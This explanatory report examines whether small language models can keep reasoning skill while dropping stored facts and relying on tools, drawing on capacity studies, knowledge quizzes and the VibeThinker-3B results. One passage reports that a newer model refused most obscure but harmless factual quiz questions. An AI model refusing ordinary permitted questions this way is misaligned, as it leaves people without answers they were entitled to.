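# Can capability be separated from broad knowledge? Small specialist models and their dependence on external tools

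## What would a small model without broad knowledge be?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general models, which developers train on very broad data for use on almost any task. These models learn a great many facts in training, from the boiling point of nitrogen to the plots of minor novels. Some researchers and company heads have instead proposed a small model that stores few facts, reasons well or does one job well, and uses connected software to look up the facts it lacks. Such a model is called a specialist model when developers train, tune or cut it down for a narrow set of tasks.

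The proposal assumes that capability can be separated from knowledge. Capability here means being able to carry out a kind of task, such as proving a theorem, writing a program or filling in a form, rather than stating facts. People often have one without the other. A good accountant, for example, can take on a client in an unfamiliar trade. But language models acquire both in a way that has no close human parallel.

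### Parameters and training

A neural network is a long calculation, and its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in it that training sets. Each parameter is usually stored in 16 or 32 bits. It starts at a random value, and training adjusts it billions of times by comparing the model's predictions with real text, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*. A model's size is its number of parameters, and multiplying that by the bytes per parameter gives the storage it needs. The programmer Simon Willison recorded an example in 2023 from a lecture by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI: Llama 70B has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it fills 140 gigabytes. Most models use every parameter at every step, but a mixture of experts uses only some of them for each piece of text, so its active size is much smaller than its total size.

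Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives text from across the internet, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, to train a model to operate a computer, people record themselves doing tasks and the model learns to predict their actions (ishankhire, *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, 2026). Developers now usually add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code puzzles, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer. In his review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy credits this stage with teaching models to break a problem into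 intermediate calculations and to go back when an approach fails.

Two common ways to get a small model from a large one are pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Sean Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* gives an intuition for why distillation works so well. Ordinary text supplies one right answer at each point, so if the text has "five", a network that predicted "5" is penalized as much as one that predicted "sausage". A large model can instead supply its probabilities for all the possible answers, with "5" ranked close behind "five", and the small model learns from all of them.

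Pretraining doesn't separate facts from skills. A chemistry textbook might include the line "a mole of sodium weighs 23 grams, so 46 grams is two moles." The network needs a stored fact to predict "23" and has to divide to predict "two". The training software scores both predictions in the same way and adjusts the same parameters for both. In a July 2024 post that Willison reproduced, Karpathy compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in which the candidate must recite arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. Karpathy also wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A network trained this way learns to think partly because thinking helps it recite.

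A model's parametric knowledge is the facts stored in its weights, which it can state without looking anything up. Researchers measure it with closed-book tests, where the model has no access to outside information; open-book tests allow that access. Parametric knowledge is broad but imprecise. In an October 2025 interview with Karpathy, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared how much storage a model has per token in its weights and in its context, the text it has in front of it when answering. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token. The context takes up about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. A model asked about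 a book tends to get it roughly right, and it does much better with the chapter in its context. If that holds generally, a model that can look facts up loses little by not storing them in its weights.

### The cognitive core

At a conference held by the data company Snowflake in early June 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, described the extreme version as "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", running very fast, with a context of a trillion tokens and access to every tool imaginable. Whether the model contained the knowledge would not matter. *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* (Constellation Research, 2025) reports that he also called using models as a database "sort of ridiculous" and expensive. *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI would be* (Windows Central, 2025) quotes him calling the tiny model a platonic ideal that OpenAI was not about to ship.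 The trillion-token context shows why, since at Patel's 320 kilobytes per token it would fill 320 petabytes of working memory. Small models need less memory per token than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and newer designs have cut the figure, but a tiny model with that context would still need an enormous machine.

Karpathy's version is more modest, and it gave the idea its name. His post of 27 June 2025, summarised in Blockchain.News's *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), described a race to build a "cognitive core": a model of a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as it can in favour of capability and runs all the time on every personal computer. *Cognitive Core* (2026), a glossary entry from the technology research institute Envisioning, lists the features Karpathy had in mind. The model would handle text, images and sound, and make heavy use of tools.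 It could run at reduced strength, or reason for longer when a problem called for it. Small add-on sets of parameters would adapt it to its owner, and it would send tasks to larger models in the cloud when its confidence was low.

Karpathy argued in the October interview that pretraining does two unrelated things: it picks up knowledge, and it builds the internal circuits that make a model intelligent. He thinks researchers should find ways to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits. He guessed that in twenty years people could have a productive conversation with a core of a billion parameters, and that it would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. He said today's models are so large because the internet is mostly rubbish (stock tickers, spam, broken pages) and compressing all of it is "memory work instead of cognitive work". Better models could help clean the training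 data, and a small model could then learn from a large one by distillation. This is why he had said in 2024 that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller.

Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters is an intuition, and he presented it as one. Patel asked why the core should not be far smaller, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, was already much better than the original GPT-4, which had over a trillion. Karpathy had no calculation to answer with, only the feeling that anything interesting should need "at least a billion knobs". More important for what follows, he set a minimum for how much the model should know, which Altman had not. He argued that a model that looks up everything cannot think in its head, so the cognitive core would have much less knowledge than current models but would keep a basic curriculum, minus the esoteric part.

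The simplest reason for wanting a small model without broad knowledge is cost. Goedecke asks why a model deciding which email in an inbox matters most should multiply through the weights that store the order of the Kings of England. Fetching a short summary by search is cheaper by orders of magnitude. Another reason, given in van der Giessen's *Models Are Getting Dumber on Purpose* (2026), is that facts go out of date but procedures don't. Algebra works as it did in 1970, but prices and software interfaces change every month, and updating a fact in the weights means training the model again.

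A second motive, to fit a capable model on a phone, has weakened somewhat since 2025. That year, Goedecke estimated that a phone trying to run a leading model would need about 30 seconds per token, because it would have to keep moving weights in and out of memory. By July 2026 the start-up PrismML had a 27-billion-parameter model for the iPhone, as Hall reported in *PrismML releases Bonsai 27B, claiming first major AI model of its size* (2026). The larger of Apple's own two on-device models has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time, according to Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*. Apple's strongest local models still require recent hardware, which among its phones means at least an iPhone 17 Pro, as Krause noted in *Apple Foundation Modelle*. But developers no longer have to shrink a model to a billion parameters to run it on a phone, and with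 20 billion they have less need to leave out factual knowledge.

Privacy is a stronger reason to run a model locally than to leave broad knowledge out of it. A model on the user's own device can read private files without sending them anywhere, and it works offline. But each time it looks up a fact through an outside service, someone else can log the query, so a model that knows less may disclose more. Storing documents on the device would avoid this, but it would use some of the space saved by leaving facts out of the weights.

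The most interesting reason is that less memory might make a model think better. Karpathy believes that models rely on what they remember and so do badly on anything unlike the internet, whereas people memorise poorly and have to find general patterns. The example comes from nanochat, a small language-model project for which Karpathy had written a custom routine to keep eight graphics processors in step. Coding assistants kept trying to bring back the standard component because, as Karpathy put it in a phrase quoted by Willison (2025), they had "too much memory" of the typical ways of doing things. This is one programmer's anecdote, and it doesn't fit the proposal neatly, because the memory that got in the way was a habit of how people usually write code. A model could lose its broad factual knowledge and still keep that habit.

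### What the word "knowledge" covers

Suppose the owner of a small factory asks an assistant, "Which of my suppliers is oldest?" A correct answer draws on four different things people call knowledge, and a lookup can replace some of them much more fully than others.

Some of it consists of isolated facts, in this case the suppliers' names and the relevant dates. A lookup can replace these completely. Here the lookup is necessary, because no general model, however large, has the factory's purchase ledger in its weights. If the owner is asking about founding dates, a large model may recall that Siemens began in 1847, while a small one has to look it up in a company register, but both give the same date.

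Concepts are harder to leave to external tools. The model needs to understand what a supplier is, and that "oldest" could mean the firm founded first or the one the factory has bought from longest. It may also need to know roughly what a merger is to judge whether a company formed in 2010 from two Victorian ones counts as new. A dictionary entry helps only if the model already understands the words in it. Van der Giessen draws a similar distinction, saying that a small model can know what the database program PostgreSQL is for and roughly how it works without knowing which version added a given feature. Van der Giessen argues that this broad but shallow knowledge should stay in the weights, because without it a model cannot tell what a question is about, what to look up, or whether a source is plausible.

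The model also needs procedures. To find the earliest date, it has to compare years before months, set blank entries aside, and notice that 03/04/98 means different days in London and New York. It could fetch written instructions for all this, but it would still have to follow them. Software can carry out some procedures (any database can sort by date), but the model still has to recognise that the question calls for sorting. Karpathy's list of what the core should keep, "algorithms for thought" and the idea of an experiment, consists mostly of procedures.

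The last kind of knowledge is how a particular tool works. In the factory example, this includes knowing that there is a supplier database, that one of its fields records the date of the first order, and that it can sort records. A developer can put these details in the model's context, so the model doesn't need to have learned them in advance. It does need the general skill of reading such a description and turning a question into a valid request.

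The cognitive core is most reasonably understood as a model that drops isolated facts but keeps concepts, procedures and the skill of using tools. It is uncertain whether training can separate the facts from the rest so cleanly, and Goedecke doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from the concrete facts a model learned it from.

### One tool call, from request to answer

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software carries out. The model only produces text. An ordinary program runs the model, checks its output for tool calls, and returns the results to it.

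The developer describes the available tools before any question arrives. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) includes an example of such a prompt. Under this prompt, the model has a list of Python functions, may call them at any point in its reasoning, and must use no others. A placeholder marks where the program inserts the descriptions. For the factory, one description might cover a function called `find_suppliers`, which can sort by name or date of first order and limit the number of results.

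When the owner asks the question, the program joins it to the tool descriptions and runs the model on the whole text. The model writes a request such as `find_suppliers(sort_by="first_order", order="ascending", limit=1)` instead of an answer. This request is only text until the program acts on it. Similarly, in ishankhire's example of a computer-using model, the output `click(x=3, y=2)` does nothing until other software parses it and carries it out. The program recognises the request, checks that the function exists and that the owner may see the data, and sends it on. The request stays within the factory's office if the database is there. If an accounting company hosts the data, the request goes through an external API, an interface to a service run outside the model, often by another organisation.

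Suppose the database returns a record showing a first order with Harlow Fasteners on 12 March 1994. The program adds this record to the end of the text and runs the model again. With the record in its context, the model writes that the longest-standing supplier is Harlow Fasteners, since March 1994. Fetching documents or records and placing them in the text a model reads is called retrieval.

Even an exchange this short can go wrong at several points. The model might sort by each record's creation date, which for most of the suppliers could be the day the factory changed its software. The database might list blank dates first, so that the query returns a supplier with no date. The model has to understand the procedure to see that a blank is not an early date, and retrieval does not supply that understanding.

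Longer tasks repeat the loop. To find the suppliers' founding dates, the model would have to get the list of suppliers, look up each one in a company register, and perhaps send a complicated merger history to a larger model. A model that divides a task this way and passes the parts to tools or other models is called an orchestrator. The cognitive core, which can consult larger models in the cloud, would often act as one.

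### Degrees of dependence

Removing a tool shows how much a model depends on it. If the model does its task just as well without the tool, the tool was optional, like a calculator for adding two small numbers. If the work gets worse but stays acceptable, the tool was helpful. For example, a general model's summary of a well-known law may miss last month's amendment without web search, but may still be useful. If the model can no longer do its intended task at an acceptable level, the tool was essential and the model is tool-dependent.

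By this definition, even the most powerful general model is tool-dependent for the supplier question, since it cannot infer the contents of a private ledger. Dependence varies with the model, the task and the standard. A cognitive core would need lookup for a wider range of tasks, including many questions that a general model answers closed-book.

In November 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released a model for laptops. It has 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion of them active, and runs its middle layers three times for every token. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model built a playable flight simulator on a laptop in airplane mode, so it did not need outside services for that job. In experiments with a research variant, extra passes through the layers improved reasoning but did not raise scores on tests of factual knowledge. The company relies on search and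 tools to supply the facts the model lacks.

The supplier question is also close to a bounded task, one whose inputs, permitted actions and test of success someone can state in advance. The request "Advise me on whether to change suppliers" is not bounded in this way. Small models are most likely to succeed at bounded tasks, because the developer can work out beforehand which facts the model will need and which tools will supply them.

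Whether the whole proposal can work comes down to two questions, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

We can test whether capability survives the loss of broad knowledge by comparing a general model with one that has far less knowledge stored in its parameters. We give both models every particular fact that a task requires and see whether the second does the task as well as the first. We supply the facts because if a model fails only because it lacks a date, that failure is not evidence about its reasoning.

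How much of a task can a model leave to outside services when it isn't given the facts it needs? It has to notice what it lacks, choose a tool, write a valid request and judge the result. It also has to finish the task to an acceptable standard even when services are slow, wrong, changed without notice or switched off, sometimes deliberately by whoever controls them.

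## How much of a model's size goes to storing facts?

A cognitive core saves space only if the facts it leaves out take up much of a general model. Researchers can only indirectly estimate how much space facts take up, because training adjusts the same parameters for facts and for skills. Some train small networks only on invented facts and count how many fit. Others test existing models of many sizes on factual questions and measure how many more the larger ones answer correctly.

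### Counting facts in bits

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fact with *n* equally likely values takes log₂ *n* bits to store. If a university is equally likely to have opened in any of 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no questions can distinguish 512 possibilities.

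Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this unit to measure how much a network can learn. They invented up to 20 million people and drew each one's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns, each person's details come to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The draws had to be random so that a network couldn't infer one detail from another and would have to store each of them. With real people, you can often guess where someone lives from where they work.

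A program turned the records into short English biographies in many wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on them from scratch. They then measured the probability each network gave to the correct value of each fact. The number of bits learned about a fact is log₂ of the number of possible values plus log₂ of that probability. For a birth city with 200 possible values, a network has learned 7.6 bits if it gives the right city a probability of 1, 6.6 bits if the probability is 1/2, and nothing if it is 1/200. The network's capacity in bits per parameter is the total number of bits learned about all the people, divided by the number of parameters.

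Networks with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, but repetition mattered a lot. Networks reached 2 bits only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and they stored about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. They could also use the facts they had learned. After training on questions about half of the people, they could answer most questions about the other half.

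Rounding the trained network's parameters from 16 bits to 8, which halves the storage it needs, removed almost no knowledge. Rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, though Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, and a better one might lose less. A developer who rounds this far to fit a model on a phone may remove facts even though the number of parameters stays the same.

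In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained networks on strings of random tokens and measured how much each string could be compressed using the trained network. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any compression must come from memory. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. On real text, the networks memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace some of that memorised content with general patterns.

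Both numbers depend on the experimental setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats this kind of measurement on random labels with another family of small networks and gets about 0.8 bits. For a rough calculation about facts, 2 bits is the most sensible choice, because Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies are the closest of the test data to real facts and their networks could answer questions about them.

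### What three billion parameters could hold

A model with three billion parameters, the size of the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B, holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. At 9 bits each, it could store about 670 million founding years.

No real model of this size could come close, partly because a year is useless without the name of its institution. If a name takes 40 bits, a name and a year together take 49, and the count falls to about 120 million. Further facts about the same institution would not require storing the name again. Names took far fewer bits in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, only about 3 each, because the 20 million names were drawn from a fixed pool of 160 million.

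Most facts also appear too rarely in training. If each fact appears 100 times instead of 1,000, the model's capacity drops to 1 bit per parameter and the 120 million becomes 60 million. Many facts about small museums and minor officials appear far fewer than 100 times. The model also can't use all its parameters for facts, because it needs some for grammar, concepts and procedures.

Junk in the training data can reduce the number of useful facts a model stores. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the text described so many different people that each appeared too rarely for the network to learn about them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the network's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify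 Wikipedia, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

This is good evidence for Karpathy's complaint that models waste effort on the rubbish of the internet. But it doesn't quite support the remedy of a model with fewer facts, because cleaner data would let a small model hold more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model of 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The estimate is loose because they counted the words (about 20 billion) but only assumed that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If it is even roughly right, today's small models lack knowledge partly because of how developers train them.

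### How knowledge grows with size in real models

Working models are trained on data that repeats facts unevenly and includes junk, and their skills need the same parameters as their facts. The synthetic experiments control all three conditions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures how much working models know despite them. (This is Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The study first appeared in April 2026, and Li later revised it.

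The quiz has 1,400 questions that a model should not be able to answer by reasoning alone. Many ask for the year an institution opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each, with the help of six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if a model of 32 billion parameters gets it right and one of 7.6 billion doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that all six models got wrong. Li then dropped 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and scored each model by its average share of correct answers across the tiers.

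Li ran the quiz on 93 open models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or a little under 5 for each doubling. Size alone accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). That is a tight fit for models from 19 developers with different training data, although Li left out some models that refused too many questions or that later training had damaged.

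The line is much less useful in reverse, for estimating a model's size from its score. Li's 90 per cent interval extends about threefold in either direction, so a model that scores like a typical 30-billion-parameter model might have anywhere from 10 billion to nearly 100 billion parameters. The first version of the study nevertheless estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. They also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. Li replied that AI agents had generated the study in about four days and agreed that it could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version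 changed the scoring and reports size estimates as ranges.

For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted knowledge better than active size, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of this gap is an artefact, because most of the models had similar active sizes. The typical prediction error was only about 13 per cent larger with active size. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found, under controlled conditions, that knowledge tracked total size more closely than active size. A network with 32 experts in each layer used less than a tenth of its parameters at a time, yet it held only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary network of the same total size.

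Facts therefore take up memory more than computation. A mixture-of-experts model already avoids most of the wasted multiplication that Goedecke complained of, but it still has to store all its weights, and memory may be the harder limit on a phone.

What a model knows also depends on more than its size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used software to check whether the references existed. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. Among 16 models that use all their parameters at every step, size and the amount of literature on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in the quality of the references. Within single model families, they explained between 74 and 94 per cent.

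A network may store more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition in training strengthens a fact's signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. On this account, a small model can be as reliable on a popular subject as a large model is on an obscure one.

Smith and colleagues also come closest to estimating what share of a model stores facts. In three of the four model families, recall improved with size at 54 to 59 per cent of their theory's benchmark rate. They consider this consistent with models using roughly half their parameters for something other than facts. The benchmark depends on assumed values that they could not check from their data, so the estimate of half is closer to a guess than a measurement.

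### The densing law

Small models have improved much faster on other tests. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4.

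They calculated this for 29 open models on five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months (its natural logarithm rose by about 0.007 a day). For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024, matched a 7-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral had released four months earlier.

Li tested whether factual knowledge follows the same law, using 100 open models released from September 2023 to June 2026. Under that law, quiz scores would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed model size. They rose by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a similar comparison, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose by 0.03, though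 only ten of the models had published SimpleQA results.

More frequent refusals by newer models don't seem to explain the flat trend, although Li's revised scoring counts a refusal as ignorance and can therefore hide what a model knows. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. But the trend was also flat in the first version of the quiz, which took marks off for wrong answers and so rewarded a model for refusing. It stayed flat when Sturb and LawrenceC controlled for the developer and the model family, and they accept this result while rejecting the size estimates.

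The evidence for the densing law itself is weaker. Sturb and LawrenceC object that Xiao and colleagues calibrated it with tiny models of their own and didn't account for computing power. A developer can improve a small model by training it for longer, which would show up as higher density. Li adds that well-known tests tend to end up in training data. It's reasonable to believe that small models have become much better at mathematics and code at a given size, but not that a precise doubling time applies to reasoning in general.

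The law also supports the cognitive core less strongly than it first seems to. Xiao and colleagues found that pruning and distillation usually produced models with a lower density than the originals, and Karpathy's plan relies on distillation. In 2024, at least, the best small models were not made simply by shrinking large ones.

*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison between facts and skills. The computation needed to train a model is roughly six times its parameters times its training tokens, so a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The smallest budget in the study could train a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, or a 200-million-parameter model on 5 billion. Roberts and colleagues trained models of many sizes at nine budgets and looked for the size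 that did best on knowledge questions and the size that did best on code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

Models did best on knowledge tasks with more parameters, and on code tasks with more training data. This difference might only have reflected how much of the training text was relevant to each skill, so the researchers varied the mix at the smallest budget. With equal shares of relevant text, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code. The researchers suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

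The difference matters in practice because developers usually choose a model's size by its performance on a sample of held-out text. Changing the skills in that sample moved the best size by more than 30 per cent at the smallest compute budget and by more than 10 per cent at the three largest. But the best model size for code also grew as the training text included more code.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

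A closed-book quiz can't distinguish a fact that a model never stored from one that it stored but can't recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the passage. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, using two wordings in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model had to name the club given the band and the band given the club. They counted the model as knowing a fact only if it usually got all four questions right.

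The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they had to answer immediately. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63 per cent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85 per cent of the popular ones.

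These results are about large models and fairly prominent facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. A model the size of Karpathy's imagined core would not have stored most of these facts. Even the largest models have gaps among more obscure facts, with the best scores in the seventh tier of Li's quiz between 22 and 28 per cent.

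Letting a model reason before it answers helps it recall many facts that it has stored but can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models designed for it answer correctly on 40 to 65 per cent of these facts, and on at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. This seems odd at first, because a question such as where a band first played doesn't require any reasoning.

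Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps models recall facts. The first is that writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers. They replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Even this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of factual questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Filler never did as well as real reasoning.

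The second reason is that the model's reasoning on such questions tends to list related facts, which make the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with its reasoning switched off. The list alone restored most of the benefit of reasoning, as measured by how often at least one of many attempts was right.

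Training can improve recall too. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for answering factual questions correctly without reasoning. They then tested the models on facts not in the training questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27 per cent relative to its starting level. One version of Llama went from 30 to 46 per cent on a set of questions people had typed into Google. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the same answers, so the training had mostly made stored facts easier to recall. On SimpleQA, where the original models were rarely right, training produced no meaningful gain.

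All this makes it harder to divide a model into facts and reasoning. Two models of the same size may store the same facts but score differently on a quiz because one reasons better, so the quiz partly measures reasoning. Reasoning may also depend on stored facts. If a model finds one fact by recalling related ones, removing those could make the remaining facts harder to reach. None of these studies removed facts to test this, but Gekhman and colleagues did find that when a model made up a related fact along the way, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. A core with few facts of its own would have fewer true related facts to draw on, and it would have to fetch them from an external database instead of inventing them.

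## Can a small model reason as well as a large one while knowing less?

A model with three billion parameters cannot store most of the facts that a large model can. In *VibeThinker-3B* (June 2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, reported that a model of this size could match some of the largest models at competition mathematics and programming, but did much worse on graduate-level science questions. They concluded that reasoning takes far fewer parameters than knowledge does.

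### How Weibo trained the model

Weibo started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already pretrained, and trained it further in four steps.

The first step was distillation from stronger models. The researchers gathered mathematics problems with trusted answers and programming problems with automated tests, and expanded them into many new problems. Strong teacher models then wrote several complete solutions to each problem. The researchers kept different correct solutions to the same problem, but removed wrong solutions and any text that overlapped with the tests they planned to evaluate the model on. VibeThinker learned to predict the remaining solutions, first from the whole collection and then from only the hard problems with long solutions. A problem counted as hard if Weibo's earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, failed it in at least six of eight attempts.

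During this step the researchers saved copies of the model at intervals. For each subject they chose the copy that found the most valid solutions over several attempts, even if another copy was right more often on its first attempt. They then combined the parameters of the chosen copies into one model. They wanted varied solutions because the next step can reward a good method only if the model sometimes uses it.

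The second step was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in the order mathematics, code, science. The model attempts each problem several times, and software marks the attempts. A problem that the model always solves has nothing left to teach it, and one that it never solves gives it no success to learn from. The researchers therefore gave each problem a weight that depends on *p*, the share of attempts that were correct:

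w = exp(−γD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

D measures how far *p* is from one half, and γ is a positive number that sets how strongly that distance lowers the weight. A problem solved half the time has D = 0 and so a weight of 1. With γ = 1, a problem solved seven times out of eight has a weight of 0.73. The last round of the mathematics stage moved some of the reward from long correct solutions to short ones, to discourage padding.

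The third step was self-distillation. Training on one subject can damage what a model learned in another, so the researchers collected correct solutions from the copies saved after the mathematics, code and science stages and trained a single model on all of them. They favoured solutions to which this model still assigned a low probability, because it had more to learn from those. The last step used reinforcement learning to train the model to follow instructions, such as those about format and length.

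The researchers did not test the effect of leaving out each step. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that nobody can therefore tell how much of the improvement came from any one step.

### Where the model matches larger ones

VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3 per cent on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.7 per cent. The researchers also submitted VibeThinker-3B's programs to eight contests on LeetCode, a site for programming puzzles. The model made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of its 128 programs passed all the hidden tests. By comparison, 122 of the programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed, as did 127 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The contests took place in the five weeks to 31 May 2026, so the solutions had little time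 to leak into the training data.

The result was very different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, where VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9.

The table also includes Xu and colleagues' results on two harder contest tests. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, and OJBench is a set of competition programming problems.

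| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 89.3 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 73.8 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 93.2 | 90.0 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 90.2 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | 91.7 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

Small differences in the table mean little because Weibo took most of the rival models' scores from their developers or public leaderboards and did not run every model the same way.

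VibeThinker-3B's results against GPT-OSS-120B fit the idea of a small model that reasons well and knows less. It is within 3 points on all three contest tests and 10 points behind on GPQA. Its results against Gemini 3 Pro fit less well. It is 20 points behind on OJBench, almost as far behind as on GPQA, although a programming problem states nearly all the facts needed to solve it. AIME doesn't show this difference because both models score close to full marks.

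### The Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain their results with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which divides capabilities by how they use parameters. They call reasoning with checkable answers "parameter-dense". This reasoning involves searching for a solution, keeping to constraints, noticing errors and combining steps, and a small "reasoning core" can hold these procedures because the same ones work on many different problems. They call open-ended knowledge and general competence "parameter-expansive" because a model must cover a huge number of separate facts, concepts and unusual situations, and storing one fact does little to help store another.

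This is close to Karpathy's picture of the cognitive core, but Xu and colleagues say that reasoning and stored knowledge are partly coupled, and that their model does not replace a large general one.

Roberts and colleagues found that knowledge tasks favoured more parameters and code tasks favoured more training data, which supports the hypothesis. But it may hold less well for less common programming languages. The difference between knowledge and code was larger when the researchers looked only at tests in Python, and they suspect that small models cannot compress the less common languages well. If so, programming in a rare language depends on coverage much as factual knowledge does, and VibeThinker's LeetCode results, which are all in Python, may overstate how well it can program in general.

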